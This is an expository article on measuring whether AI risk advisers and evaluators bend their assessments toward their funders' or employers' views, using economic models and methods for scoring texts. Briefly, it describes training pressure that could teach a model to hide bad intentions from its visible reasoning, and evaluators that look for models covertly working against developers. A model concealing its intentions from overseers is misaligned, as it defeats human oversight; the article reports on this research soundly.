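# Measuring whether AI risk advisers bend their assessments toward their principals' views

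## What it means for an adviser's assessment to bend

Companies, governments, charitable funders and campaign groups all ask people to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence is, or soon will be. The adviser is anyone who supplies such a judgement, whether on staff, under contract or on a panel. The principal is the person or body that employs the adviser, or commissions or funds the work, and receives the result. An assessment bends, or is shaded, when the adviser knowingly or unknowingly reports something closer to the principal's view than the adviser's own evidence warrants. Economists, scholars of foreign policy and forensic psychologists have studied versions of this problem. It is harder to detect in AI risk because much of the evidence is held inside companies, and few outsiders can check how an adviser interprets it.

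An adviser's assessment can bend toward alarm as well as toward reassurance, though the familiar example is a company scientist who plays down a danger. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If a forecaster employed by one of those leaders drifted toward the leader's opinion, the forecaster would predict faster progress than the evidence supports. The same leader may be quite calm about the company's own current model, so the principal's view has to be defined for a specific question and date. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings "very low" in one risk report and "low" in the next, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk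 Report* (2026).

### Who advises, and for whom

Company staff stand closest to their principal. When Anthropic assessed in 2025 whether its models might sabotage the people using them, its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a critical review, which the company released with the assessment, as the post *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* explains. OpenAI employs economists who study, among other things, which jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, relaying a story in WIRED, described claims that the company had become guarded about publishing that team's negative findings and that the data scientist Tom Cunningham left over it. (A report that never appears leaves nothing to compare with the principal's view, so withholding needs separate treatment.)

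Outside evaluators examine a company's models without joining its staff. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers, METR examines alignment and monitoring, Transluce checks OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire analyses models while they train.

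These evaluators are funded in different ways. METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. Apollo generally asks for a market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. This arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists freedom from financial dependence among the things an evaluator needs. Anthropic's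 *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Government institutes answer to ministers and officials but depend on companies for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements.

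Funders are principals too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts to forecast potentially harmful capabilities, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The *Funders* page of the research nonprofit Epoch AI lists a grant of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such grants show who might influence an adviser, but not whether any adviser's assessment bent. The same donors can even be suspected of influence in opposite directions. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed a claim, which Protos had not verified, that one network of donors with a stake in Anthropic sustains both favourable safety reviews of the company and alarmist journalism about AI. Testing such a claim requires first specifying which principal, and which of the principal's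 views, the adviser is supposed to be leaning toward.

### The bending coefficient

Write *m* for the honest estimate, meaning what the adviser would report if only accuracy mattered, after treating the principal's view as evidence. Write *P* for the principal's view and *r* for the report. Then

r = m + β(P − m)

where β, the bending coefficient, is the share of the distance from the honest estimate to the principal's view that the report moves. Suppose an adviser honestly puts the chance of some harm at 30%, the principal believes 10%, and β is 0.25. The gap is 20 points downward, a quarter of that is 5, and the adviser reports 25%. Give the same adviser an alarmed principal who believes 70%, and the report becomes 40%. A β of 0 means a straight report and a β of 1 an echo. A negative β means that the adviser leans away from the principal, as someone anxious to look independent might.

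Solving the formula for β gives β = (r − m)/(P − m). An outsider can often find *r* and *P* on paper but has to estimate *m*, and small changes in that estimate can change β a lot. In the case above, guessing 26% for the honest estimate gives a β of about 0.06, while guessing 34% gives about 0.38. β is even less reliable when the adviser and principal nearly agree. If the honest estimate is 30% and the principal believes 28%, an adviser who reports 29% out of mere imprecision shows a β of 0.5. Cases where the two start far apart are therefore more informative.

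β can also mislead when probabilities are very small. Suppose an adviser's honest estimate is 1%, the principal believes 0.01%, and the adviser reports 0.1%. The report is halfway to the principal's view on a logarithmic scale, but the formula gives a β of 0.91. If the honest estimate and the principal's view are swapped, the adviser raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.1%, and β is 0.09. Measured in percentage points, a tenfold shift toward reassurance therefore looks ten times as severe as a tenfold shift toward alarm. Applying the formula to the logarithms of the probabilities removes this asymmetry and gives 0.5 in both cases.

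### Other reasons for agreement

Agreement between adviser and principal is weak evidence of bending, because at least four other things produce it.

An adviser and its principal may agree because they have the same facts. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and judged the evidence inadequate because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field supported it. An analyst who compared only the two verdicts would record complete agreement and miss that METR had rejected the company's case and relied on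 the model's record since its release.

A second possibility is honest deference, in which the adviser moves toward the principal's view because that view carries real information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, written answers and conversations with staff. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much its training effort had grown between models, and it interviewed only one employee to cross-check the written answers. It agreed that the risk was low, relying on nonpublic information for one of the models, Opus 4.1. Giving weight to a better-informed party is good practice, but a measurement that ignores it can overstate how much the adviser bent. Suppose the adviser in the worked case would have said 40% alone, learned that a principal with inside data believed 10%, and reasonably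 came down to 30%. An analyst who takes 40% as the honest estimate will compute a β of 0.5 from the report of 25%, twice the true figure. Restricted access probably makes this worse, since an evaluator who sees less has to take more on trust. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four new assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages.

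Sorting produces agreement before the adviser writes anything, because principals and advisers choose like-minded counterparts. Experts worry about the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If a company picked only reviewers who already thought its models were safe, it would receive reassuring reviews even though every one had a β of zero. Departures have the same effect. Cunningham left OpenAI and now works at METR. If Gizmodo's account of his reasons is right, OpenAI's remaining economists are on average slightly closer to the company's outlook than the group was before he left, though none of them has changed an estimate.

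An adviser and a principal may also agree because the adviser persuaded the principal. During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its visible reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor issues, largely because Anthropic had addressed the criticisms. Someone who read only the final documents would see that the two largely agreed, and could easily conclude that METR had moved toward Anthropic's view.

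### Deliberate and unconscious bending

An adviser may skew a number on purpose, to keep a contract or avoid a quarrel, or without meaning to, by checking unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning". He was talking about companies in a race, but the remark applies equally to advisers.

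The formula does not depend on intent. If an adviser's evidence supports 30% and the adviser reports 25%, the report misleads its reader by five percentage points whether or not the adviser meant it to. The correction is also the same. A reader who knows that β is 0.25 and that the principal believes 10% can recover the estimate the evidence supports: (25 − 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 30. Intent matters for blame, and to some extent for remedies. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and METR states that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. That assurance addresses deliberate softening at the last stage, but no such statement could rule out a tilt that the reviewers themselves never noticed.

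### Basic tools of measurement

A *probability forecast* assigns a numerical probability to a precisely described event. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. These numbers can go directly into the formula, whereas someone must first decide what probability a rating like "very low" stands for.

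The *Brier score* grades a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the harm in the worked case does not happen, the honest 30% scores 0.09 and the bent 25% scores 0.0625, so the bent report looks better. If the harm does happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.5625. If the true chance is 30%, the honest adviser averages 0.21 over many such questions and the bending adviser 0.2125. The difference, 0.0025, is the square of the five-point shift, and is small enough for chance to hide it over a few dozen questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about threats to humanity, had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

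*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 25% chance, about 25% of them happen. If 30% happen, the forecasts are too low, though a principal's influence is only one possible cause.

A *regression slope* estimates β from many cases at once. Researchers plot how far each report departs from the honest estimate against how far the principal's view departs from it, then fit a line to the points and take its slope. Since nobody observes the honest estimate, they can substitute a benchmark forecast made on the same question by people without ties to the principal. If the benchmark is too high, however, the adviser and principal both look low, which can be mistaken for bending and pushes the slope up toward 1.

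The *standard error* is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if someone repeated the study with new cases. An estimated β of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.2 is compatible with anything from about −0.15 to 0.65, a range that includes both no bending and a great deal of it. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With a true β of 0.25 and the same standard error, the conventional test would detect the bending only about one time in four. Raising that chance to the customary 80% takes roughly five times as many independent cases.

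Those cases are hard to find for AI risk. The catastrophes that matter most are rare or have never happened, so researchers can seldom check forecasts against outcomes. A correlation between a principal's views and an adviser's has many possible causes, because each influences the other, and selection and shared evidence also bring their views together. Nearly all the data come from a few companies, governments and funders, served by a small group of advisers who often work for several of them.

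## Incentives that lead advisers to agree with the principal

A company that asks an adviser how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe usually can't check the answer against what happens, as it could with a sales forecast. It must judge the adviser some other way, and the most convenient is to compare the adviser's assessment with its own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that this can lead advisers to conform even when the principal sincerely wants the truth, because the principal still has to give the adviser a reason to work.

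### Paying for closeness

In the model, a principal wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it. An adviser can produce a better estimate by working hard, but the principal cannot observe the work and will never learn the true answer. The principal can see how far the adviser's report is from their own estimate. Because both are estimates of the same quantity, a diligent adviser will on average land closer than a lazy one, so paying for closeness rewards effort. But the adviser can also get close by finding out what the principal thinks.

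Suppose the adviser's own evidence gives an estimate of 30, with an error variance (average squared error) of 1. The principal's estimate has an error variance of 4. The adviser has not seen that estimate but has a hint that it is about 10. The hint's error variance, relative to the principal's actual estimate, is 1. All the errors are independent, and nobody has any other information.

An adviser who cared only about accuracy would weight each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance. As evidence about the truth, the hint has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so it gets a weight of 1/6 and the adviser's own evidence gets 5/6. The honest estimate is 26.7.

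An adviser paid for closeness has to estimate something else, namely the principal's estimate. For that purpose the hint has a variance of only 1, while the adviser's own evidence has a variance of 5, because both parties' errors now stand between it and the target. The weights swap. The hint gets 5/6 and the adviser reports 13.3. Taking the principal's view to be 10, as the hint suggests,

β = (13.3 − 26.7)/(10 − 26.7) = 0.8.

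An honest adviser would give the hint a small but nonzero weight. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, likewise argue that a subordinate cannot ignore the information in a superior's instruction, even when the subordinate's own evidence contradicts it. An analyst who took 30 as the honest estimate would get a β of 0.83 here, which is nearly right. The error grows as the principal becomes better informed. If the principal's error variance were 1, the honest estimate would be 23.3 and the paid report 16.7. The true β would then be 0.5, but an analyst who still used 30 would get 0.67.

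In this set-up β equals the principal's error variance divided by the sum of that variance and the hint's, so the adviser's own accuracy does not affect it. The adviser bends more when the hint is more accurate, and an adviser who knows the principal's view exactly repeats it. The adviser also bends more when the principal is worse informed, because the adviser then has less reason to defer honestly but their pay still depends on agreement.

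The incentive also draws the adviser's effort away from researching the risk. With the original numbers, the average squared distance between the paid report and the principal's estimate is 0.83. Enough research to halve the variance of the evidence would reduce that distance only to 0.82, while halving the variance of the hint would reduce it to 0.45. For an adviser who wanted to be right about the risk, these two gains would be reversed.

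A principal who understood this could try to correct the report, but would not know exactly what hint the adviser had received, and the correction multiplies any mistake about the hint by five. An honest report would reduce the error variance of the principal's estimate from 4 to about 0.8, but the bent report reduces it only to about 3.5.

One remedy is to stop paying for performance. Prendergast found that a firm may do better without incentive contracts, accepting less effort in exchange for honesty, and that the pressure to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Apollo Research applies a version of this remedy by refusing fees that depend on the result. The client can still choose whether to hire the same evaluator again, though, and that discretion is harder to remove. Employers often rely on subjective judgement because nobody can specify every aspect of a complex job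 in a contract (Prendergast, 1999). Assessing AI risk is a job of this kind.

There is some direct evidence that leaders reward agreement. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which teams chose between courses of action, one of which looked better than it was. Leaders tended to give lower performance ratings to members who challenged the favoured option more, and to find their comments less valuable. Supportive members got higher ratings. This is evidence about how leaders judge dissent, and it does not establish that dissenters change their estimates in response.

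### Why principals announce their views

In *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts the model's logic but objects that real bosses don't behave as it implies they should. If the principal announces an estimate of 10 before the adviser starts work, the adviser can report 10 and collect full pay for no effort. A principal in the model should therefore hide the estimate until the last possible moment and stop advisers from comparing notes. But real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men generally make their opinions clear and encourage subordinates to talk to one another.

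Hanson offers two answers. Bosses may need to display dominance by showing that their subordinates go along with them. Or they may have bosses of their own, who judge them in the same way, by comparing their opinions with those of the people below them. A manager whose staff all disagree with him looks incompetent, so he makes sure they know what he thinks while appearing to welcome dissent. Hanson extends this to chief executives, who must impress investors and customers. He offers no test of either answer, and the basic model explains neither, but the second fits AI companies fairly well, because when a developer publishes an outside review alongside its own risk report, readers can see whether the two agree.

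A principal may also speak first to help the adviser's search. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a worker who gains only if the manager's final estimate is close enough to the truth, so the worker gains nothing from flattery. When the manager shares what they already know, the worker avoids duplicating effort and can search in a more useful direction. But the worker's own contribution then matters less, which can weaken the incentive to look. The manager should share when the benefit to the search is large enough. An announced opinion alone therefore doesn't show that the principal wants to hear it repeated.

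Outside reviewers of company risk reports can hardly avoid seeing the company's conclusion before they give their own. METR knew Anthropic's stated conclusion when it reviewed the company's February 2026 argument about automated research. In the pure closeness model, with the principal's view known exactly, β would be 1 and METR's review would have simply repeated Anthropic's view. METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning, so it cannot have cared only about closeness to Anthropic's view.

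### Advisers with interests of their own

An adviser may also want the principal to take a particular action. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. The receiver knows about the difference and discounts the sender's message accordingly. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The best equilibrium is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

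In a standard numerical example, the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the principal to act as if it were 10 points higher than it is. The principal would not believe an exact number, since the adviser would always add to it. The adviser can credibly convey at most whether the risk is above or below 30, and the principal then acts on the middle of that range, 65 or 15. An adviser who knows the risk is exactly 30 would like the principal to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so lying would gain the adviser nothing. With a 5-point difference in preferences, the adviser can convey up to three categories, and at 25 points or more, nothing.

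In this model, the advice loses detail but does not mislead the principal on average. A study that looked only for numbers drifting toward the principal's view would miss this distortion. Under this model, one would expect vague ratings such as "low" and "very low", although thin evidence also produces them.

Even an adviser who shares nearly all of the principal's goals may lean toward what the principal will accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a principal who might reject them all. Its example can be restated in terms of safety measures. Measure A is worth either 1 or 7 and measure B either 4 or 6, with even odds, and only the adviser knows which. Doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the principal and zero to the adviser. If the adviser always recommended the better measure, A would be worth 7 when recommended,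 but B would be worth only 5 on average, so the principal would reject B. The principal will accept B only if the adviser sometimes avoids recommending it when it is worth 4. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, the adviser therefore recommends A a third of the time, despite knowing that A is worse.

### Reputation, in both directions

Advisers also want to look competent. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) showed that news outlets have reason to slant reports toward what their audience already believes, because people who cannot check a story rate its source more highly when the story fits their beliefs.

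Suppose a principal is 80% sure that a model is safe. A new adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a bluffer who tosses a coin. If the adviser says "safe", the principal should now put the chance that the adviser is an expert at 62%. If the adviser says "unsafe", that chance falls to 29%. Both updates follow correctly from the principal's prior. But an adviser with decent though imperfect evidence of danger can see that reporting it will make them look less like an expert. If the truth will later come out, the adviser instead has an incentive to be accurate, because a correct verdict of either kind raises the chance to 67%, and a wrong one shows that the adviser is a bluffer.

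Advisers can still have reason to shade their forecasts when outcomes are checked. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) builds on earlier work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which the audience sees the outcome and uses it to judge how good the forecaster's private information was. Suppose public information points to 10, the forecaster's private signal is 30, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 20. An audience that expects honesty will infer from 20 that the private signal was 30. But the forecaster expects the truth to be about 20, so a signal of 30 will probably look inaccurate. The forecaster would do better to forecast 15, which would lead the audience to infer a signal of 20. If the outcome were never observable, forecasters who cared only about reputation would report only the public prior, 10.

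A rational audience would recognize this, so in the pure version of this model the forecaster can credibly convey only the direction of the private signal. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. The experiment also produced two patterns that the standard theory does not predict.

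Competition can push forecasters away from the consensus. If a prize goes to whoever comes closest, a forecaster who repeats the consensus will share it with many others even when right, and so has an incentive to exaggerate whatever is distinctive in their own information. Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model with both motives, herding and exaggeration, to 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, where the honest weight was about 0.13, so they were exaggerating rather than herding. The estimate assumes that forecasters started from the same prior beliefs, and overconfidence would produce much the same pattern in the data.

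Yet contests do not always encourage independence. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007) found that competition for promotion can make employees agree too much with their supervisor, especially when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. The difference seems to be that a supervisor decides who is promoted, whereas forecasts are eventually judged against growth figures. Kim and Ryu argue that people may also seek status by disobeying an instruction, since this suggests that their own information is good. Such defiance would show up as a negative β.

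### Bending without noticing

In all of these models the adviser is calculating, but advisers can also talk themselves into a convenient conclusion. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission that depended on the recommendation. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. A purely cynical adviser would take the money in either case, so the effect of timing suggests that many advisers needed to persuade themselves first, which is much harder once they have formed an honest opinion.

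The bribe in that experiment was a commission, and there was no principal whose opinion the advisers could match. An AI risk adviser's incentives are vaguer and act more slowly, and the evidence leaves more room for interpretation. Saccardo, in an article from Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that reducing ambiguity and delaying information about commissions could both limit self-deception. Reducing ambiguity would be difficult for AI risk, and delaying information about incentives is nearly impossible for staff, who know who employs them before they read any evidence.

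### What a study could test

None of this work observed people assessing AI risk. It does imply where bending should be largest.

Bending should be greater on questions whose answers never come out. A researcher could compare the same advisers, under the same principal, on whether a model will pass a given test by June and on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. The comparison needs care, because people know less about 2050 and may have better reason to defer. Forecasters who have seen the principal's view but do not depend on the principal would show how much deference is honest. (Nor does a checkable outcome guarantee honesty, since a forecaster can pass some calibration tests while still shading.)

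Bending should also be greater when the adviser learns the principal's view early. If advisers submit a sealed estimate before they see the company's conclusion, the researcher can measure how far they move afterwards. Some of that movement will be an honest response to the conclusion, so the researcher needs the same comparison group. In the worked example, replacing the hint with an exact announcement of 10 would raise its weight in an honest report only from 1/6 to 1/5, but would raise its weight in the paid report from 5/6 to 1.

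Bending should also be greater when the principal alone decides whether the work continues. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that stock analysts with a record of optimism have more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy, and that analysts' need for inside information from the firms they cover contributes to their bias. Central bank researchers also appear to do better when they find larger benefits from their bank's policies. AI evaluators often need their access renewed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw chains of thought, which only those companies could grant. If dependence matters, bending should grow as a decision on renewed access approaches and shrink where a committee makes that decision, one of the remedies Nyman and Cummins propose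 for promotions.

A study also has to distinguish an adviser's wish to please the principal from concern for their reputation in the field. When the principal holds the consensus view, both motives shift the adviser's report in the same direction. A study can separate them when the principal's view and the consensus lie on opposite sides of the adviser's evidence. For example, if most experts say 20%, the adviser's evidence supports 30% and the principal believes 50%, concern for reputation should lower the report and a wish to please the principal should raise it.

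## Scoring the positions of principals and advisers from text

To tell whether an adviser moved toward the principal, a researcher has to know where each stood before the adviser wrote the assessment. A few principals and advisers have published probabilities, but for most the only evidence is speeches, interviews, papers and policy submissions. A position score is a number based on such texts, on a scale from dismissive to alarmed about AI risk.

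The score does not have to be a probability, because β is a ratio of two distances and stays the same if the researcher shifts the whole scale or stretches it evenly. But the report, the honest estimate and the principal's view must all be scored on the same scale, and a ten-point gap must mean the same thing anywhere on it. A method that puts texts in roughly the right order can still fail the second condition.

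### Building a score

The texts used to score a principal have to predate the assessment. A chief executive who reads an alarming assessment in March may sound alarmed in April, and a researcher who scored the April speech would wrongly conclude that the adviser had followed the executive. The adviser's texts have to be older still, from before the adviser joined the principal or learned its view. Because older texts don't reflect evidence that has appeared since, researchers can adjust the adviser's score by adding the average change among unaffiliated experts. If an adviser scored 40 two years ago and comparable outsiders have since moved up by 10 points, 50 is a better guess at the adviser's honest estimate than 40.

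The scale needs a specific question. Coders asked "How alarmed is this author?" may mix together the author's views on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come and what governments should do about it. "How likely does this author think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2050?" is easier to apply, especially with a sample passage for several points on the scale. Coders also need a "not stated" option, or they will give middling scores to texts that don't address the question.

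At least two coders should then score each text separately, without seeing the author's name or employer. They should also skip quotations, because a review of a company's risk report quotes the company at length. A coder who mistakes those passages for the reviewer's opinion will score the reviewer's position as too close to the principal's.

Finally, the researcher has to check the scores against something other than text, because two methods applied to the same text can make the same mistake. Confidential survey answers, donations and signatures on open letters could all serve, but each is an imperfect measure. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that leading AI scientists and company executives both signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A signature on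 it does little, then, to distinguish people who want to halt AI development from people who lead it. An employee may also sign because the boss did, which is the influence the researcher hopes to measure.

### Economists' politics in their research papers

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, scored texts on a far larger scale, using a trained program instead of human coders, to find out whether economists' technical papers reveal their politics. They first labelled economists as left-leaning or right-leaning by matching membership lists of the American Economic Association to records of US campaign donations and to 35 petitions signed mainly by economists. Donations and petitions agreed for 237 of the 238 economists who had both donated and signed, with 164 leaning left and 73 leaning right. The remaining economist's donations showed no clear leaning.

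This gave them 2,471 labelled economists with papers in their collection of about 80,000 articles and working papers. They started with 98,479 words and phrases, kept those that left-leaning and right-leaning authors used at reliably different rates, and trained a machine-learning model to predict an author's label from them. The predictions run from −1 for left to +1 for right. They tested the model by training it on four fifths of the labelled economists and predicting the labels of the rest. They excluded from the training any paper with a co-author in the test group.

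Given one right-leaning and one left-leaning author at random, the model ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of that accuracy came from subject matter. The most predictive phrases included "child care" and "food stamps" on the left and "stock return" and "rent seeking" on the right, which mostly show what a person studies. The researchers then sorted papers into 19 fields, let each phrase count differently in each field, and averaged each author's predictions according to how much they wrote in each. Accuracy rose slightly, to 72%, when it should have fallen if the model had only been detecting fields. Many phrases leaned different ways in different fields. For example, "transaction cost" leaned right in work on labour discrimination and left in work on macroeconomic policy.

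The scores also agreed with data the model was not trained on. They correlated with 39 prominent economists' answers to policy questions in a survey. The researchers also used the method to rank journals from left to right, and the result closely matched a ranking based on a separate survey of economists about free markets (rank correlation 0.87).

They then tested whether economists' predicted politics correlated with the elasticities they report. An elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a change in something like a wage or a tax. The researchers took estimates from 237 papers on subjects such as minimum wages, job training and labour supply, arranged each set so that higher values favoured conservative policy, and ranked the estimates from 0 to 1. The slope of rank on predicted politics was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.086, which implies a gap of about a quarter of the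 whole ranking between the most left-leaning and most right-leaning teams. They also applied a standard formula for the best top tax rate, which depends on how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax. The formula gives 77% with an estimate typical of the left end of the field and 60% with one typical of the right.

As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise on quantities with little partisan meaning, such as the value of a recreational area, and found a slope of −0.012, effectively zero. Scores predicted from only the first half of each author's papers gave a slope of 0.167, so the correlation does not seem to come from economists changing their politics after seeing their results. Other checks gave weaker support. Across 324 combinations of methods, 93% of the slopes were positive, but only 29% were positive and statistically significant. When the researchers used the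 donation and petition labels themselves, they had only 46 estimates and could not distinguish the slope from zero.

These findings concern economists' own politics and involve no principals, so they are not evidence of bending. Jelveh and colleagues stress that they cannot establish a cause, since economists may choose methods that suit their expectations. Their work does show that professional norms of neutrality fail to remove a writer's leanings from technical prose, and that those leanings correlate with the numbers the writer reports. However, a model that puts 28% of pairs in the wrong order can describe the average of several hundred advisers but is too inaccurate to judge whether a particular adviser is alarmed. A researcher would also struggle to find 2,471 AI risk advisers whose behaviour reveals their views.

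### Officials' careers and officials' words

Political scientists have scored advisers without reading anything they wrote. They assembled records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings that US presidents held between 1947 and 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how inclined to favour force. Cold War surveys of foreign policy leaders had asked fifteen questions about this and recorded respondents' education, party, decade of birth, and military and diplomatic experience. The researchers used the surveys to learn how hawkishness varied with these traits, then predicted it for the people in the meetings from their biographies.

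This avoids a circularity that is hard to escape with text. If a researcher calls an adviser hawkish because of what the adviser said in a meeting, it is no discovery that hawkish advisers say hawkish things. Here the score owed nothing to the meetings, so the comparison could have failed. In fact, officials at the 80th percentile of predicted hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend a conflictual policy than officials at the 20th. (Whether such advice then changed the president's decision is a separate question.)

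The drawback is that two people with the same career get the same score, however much they disagree. The score also hardly changes over time, so it can't be used to detect whether an adviser's views drift after a change of principal. The method could still give a rough first estimate of people's views on AI risk, if a survey recorded those views along with respondents' training and past jobs. The model would have to leave out the current employer. If staff at a company tend to be alarmed about AI, a model that includes the employer will score everyone who works there as alarmed, and the researcher will find agreement between advisers and principals that the model itself created.

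Another analysis of Cold War advice did use the advisers' own words, drawn from 5,404 statements and memos from 61 crises. Its author labeled 475 passages by hand as about either an adversary's politics or its military, and trained a program that classified 88% of passages correctly in tests. The author measured uncertainty with a list of 96 words, such as "possibility" and "approximately". State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did and expressed about 12% more uncertainty.

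The author did not trust a program to measure hawkishness and coded it by hand. Hawkishness depends on what others propose, so a conventional attack is a hawkish proposal when everyone else wants to send weapons to an ally, but a dovish one when everyone else wants a nuclear strike. On this measure, civilian defence officials were more aggressive than diplomats in 30% of cases and less aggressive in 25%, with no real difference in the rest. Counting military vocabulary would have shown a large gap between the departments. Assessments of AI risk are relative in the same way. An adviser who recommends delaying a model by six weeks is more alarmed than colleagues who want to release it tomorrow, but less alarmed than colleagues who are considering a ban.

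### Scoring texts with a language model

A language model can place a text on a scale that the researcher describes in words, so it needs far fewer labelled examples, or none. The results depend heavily on how the researcher asks. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on three collections of American political texts. The researchers used them to score survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding. The reference scores came from people's earlier comparisons of thousands of pairs of texts in each collection.

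Models asked directly for a rating from 1 to 9 tend to cluster their answers on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models also clustered on different numbers, so their ratings often agreed only moderately.

A better rating uses the probabilities behind the answer. Before a model produces a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the researcher can take the average that these imply:

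s = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

where *k* runs over the ratings from 1 to 9 and p(k) is the probability that the model will answer *k*. If a model gives a 50% chance to 7, 30% to 6 and 20% to 4, the plain rating is 7 and the weighted rating is 6.1. This recovers distinctions that the single answer hides, unless the model is nearly certain of its answer, in which case there is little to average.

The researcher can instead show the model two texts at a time and ask which is more negative, or more alarmed. The Bradley-Terry model converts many such choices into scores. It assumes that text *i* beats text *j* with probability

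P(i beats j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

where z_i and z_j are the scores of the two texts, and it finds the scores that best fit all the choices. A text that wins three comparisons out of four against another gets a score about 1.1 higher, the natural logarithm of 3. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no zero of its own. A study of bending would have to put principals' and advisers' texts into one connected set of comparisons, or their scores would not be comparable.

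The last option is to fine-tune a smaller model by training it on pairs of texts that people have already judged. The model then scores each text alone. The table gives the rank correlation with the human reference scores, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Both rows for Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open-weight model, come from prompts that included five worked examples.

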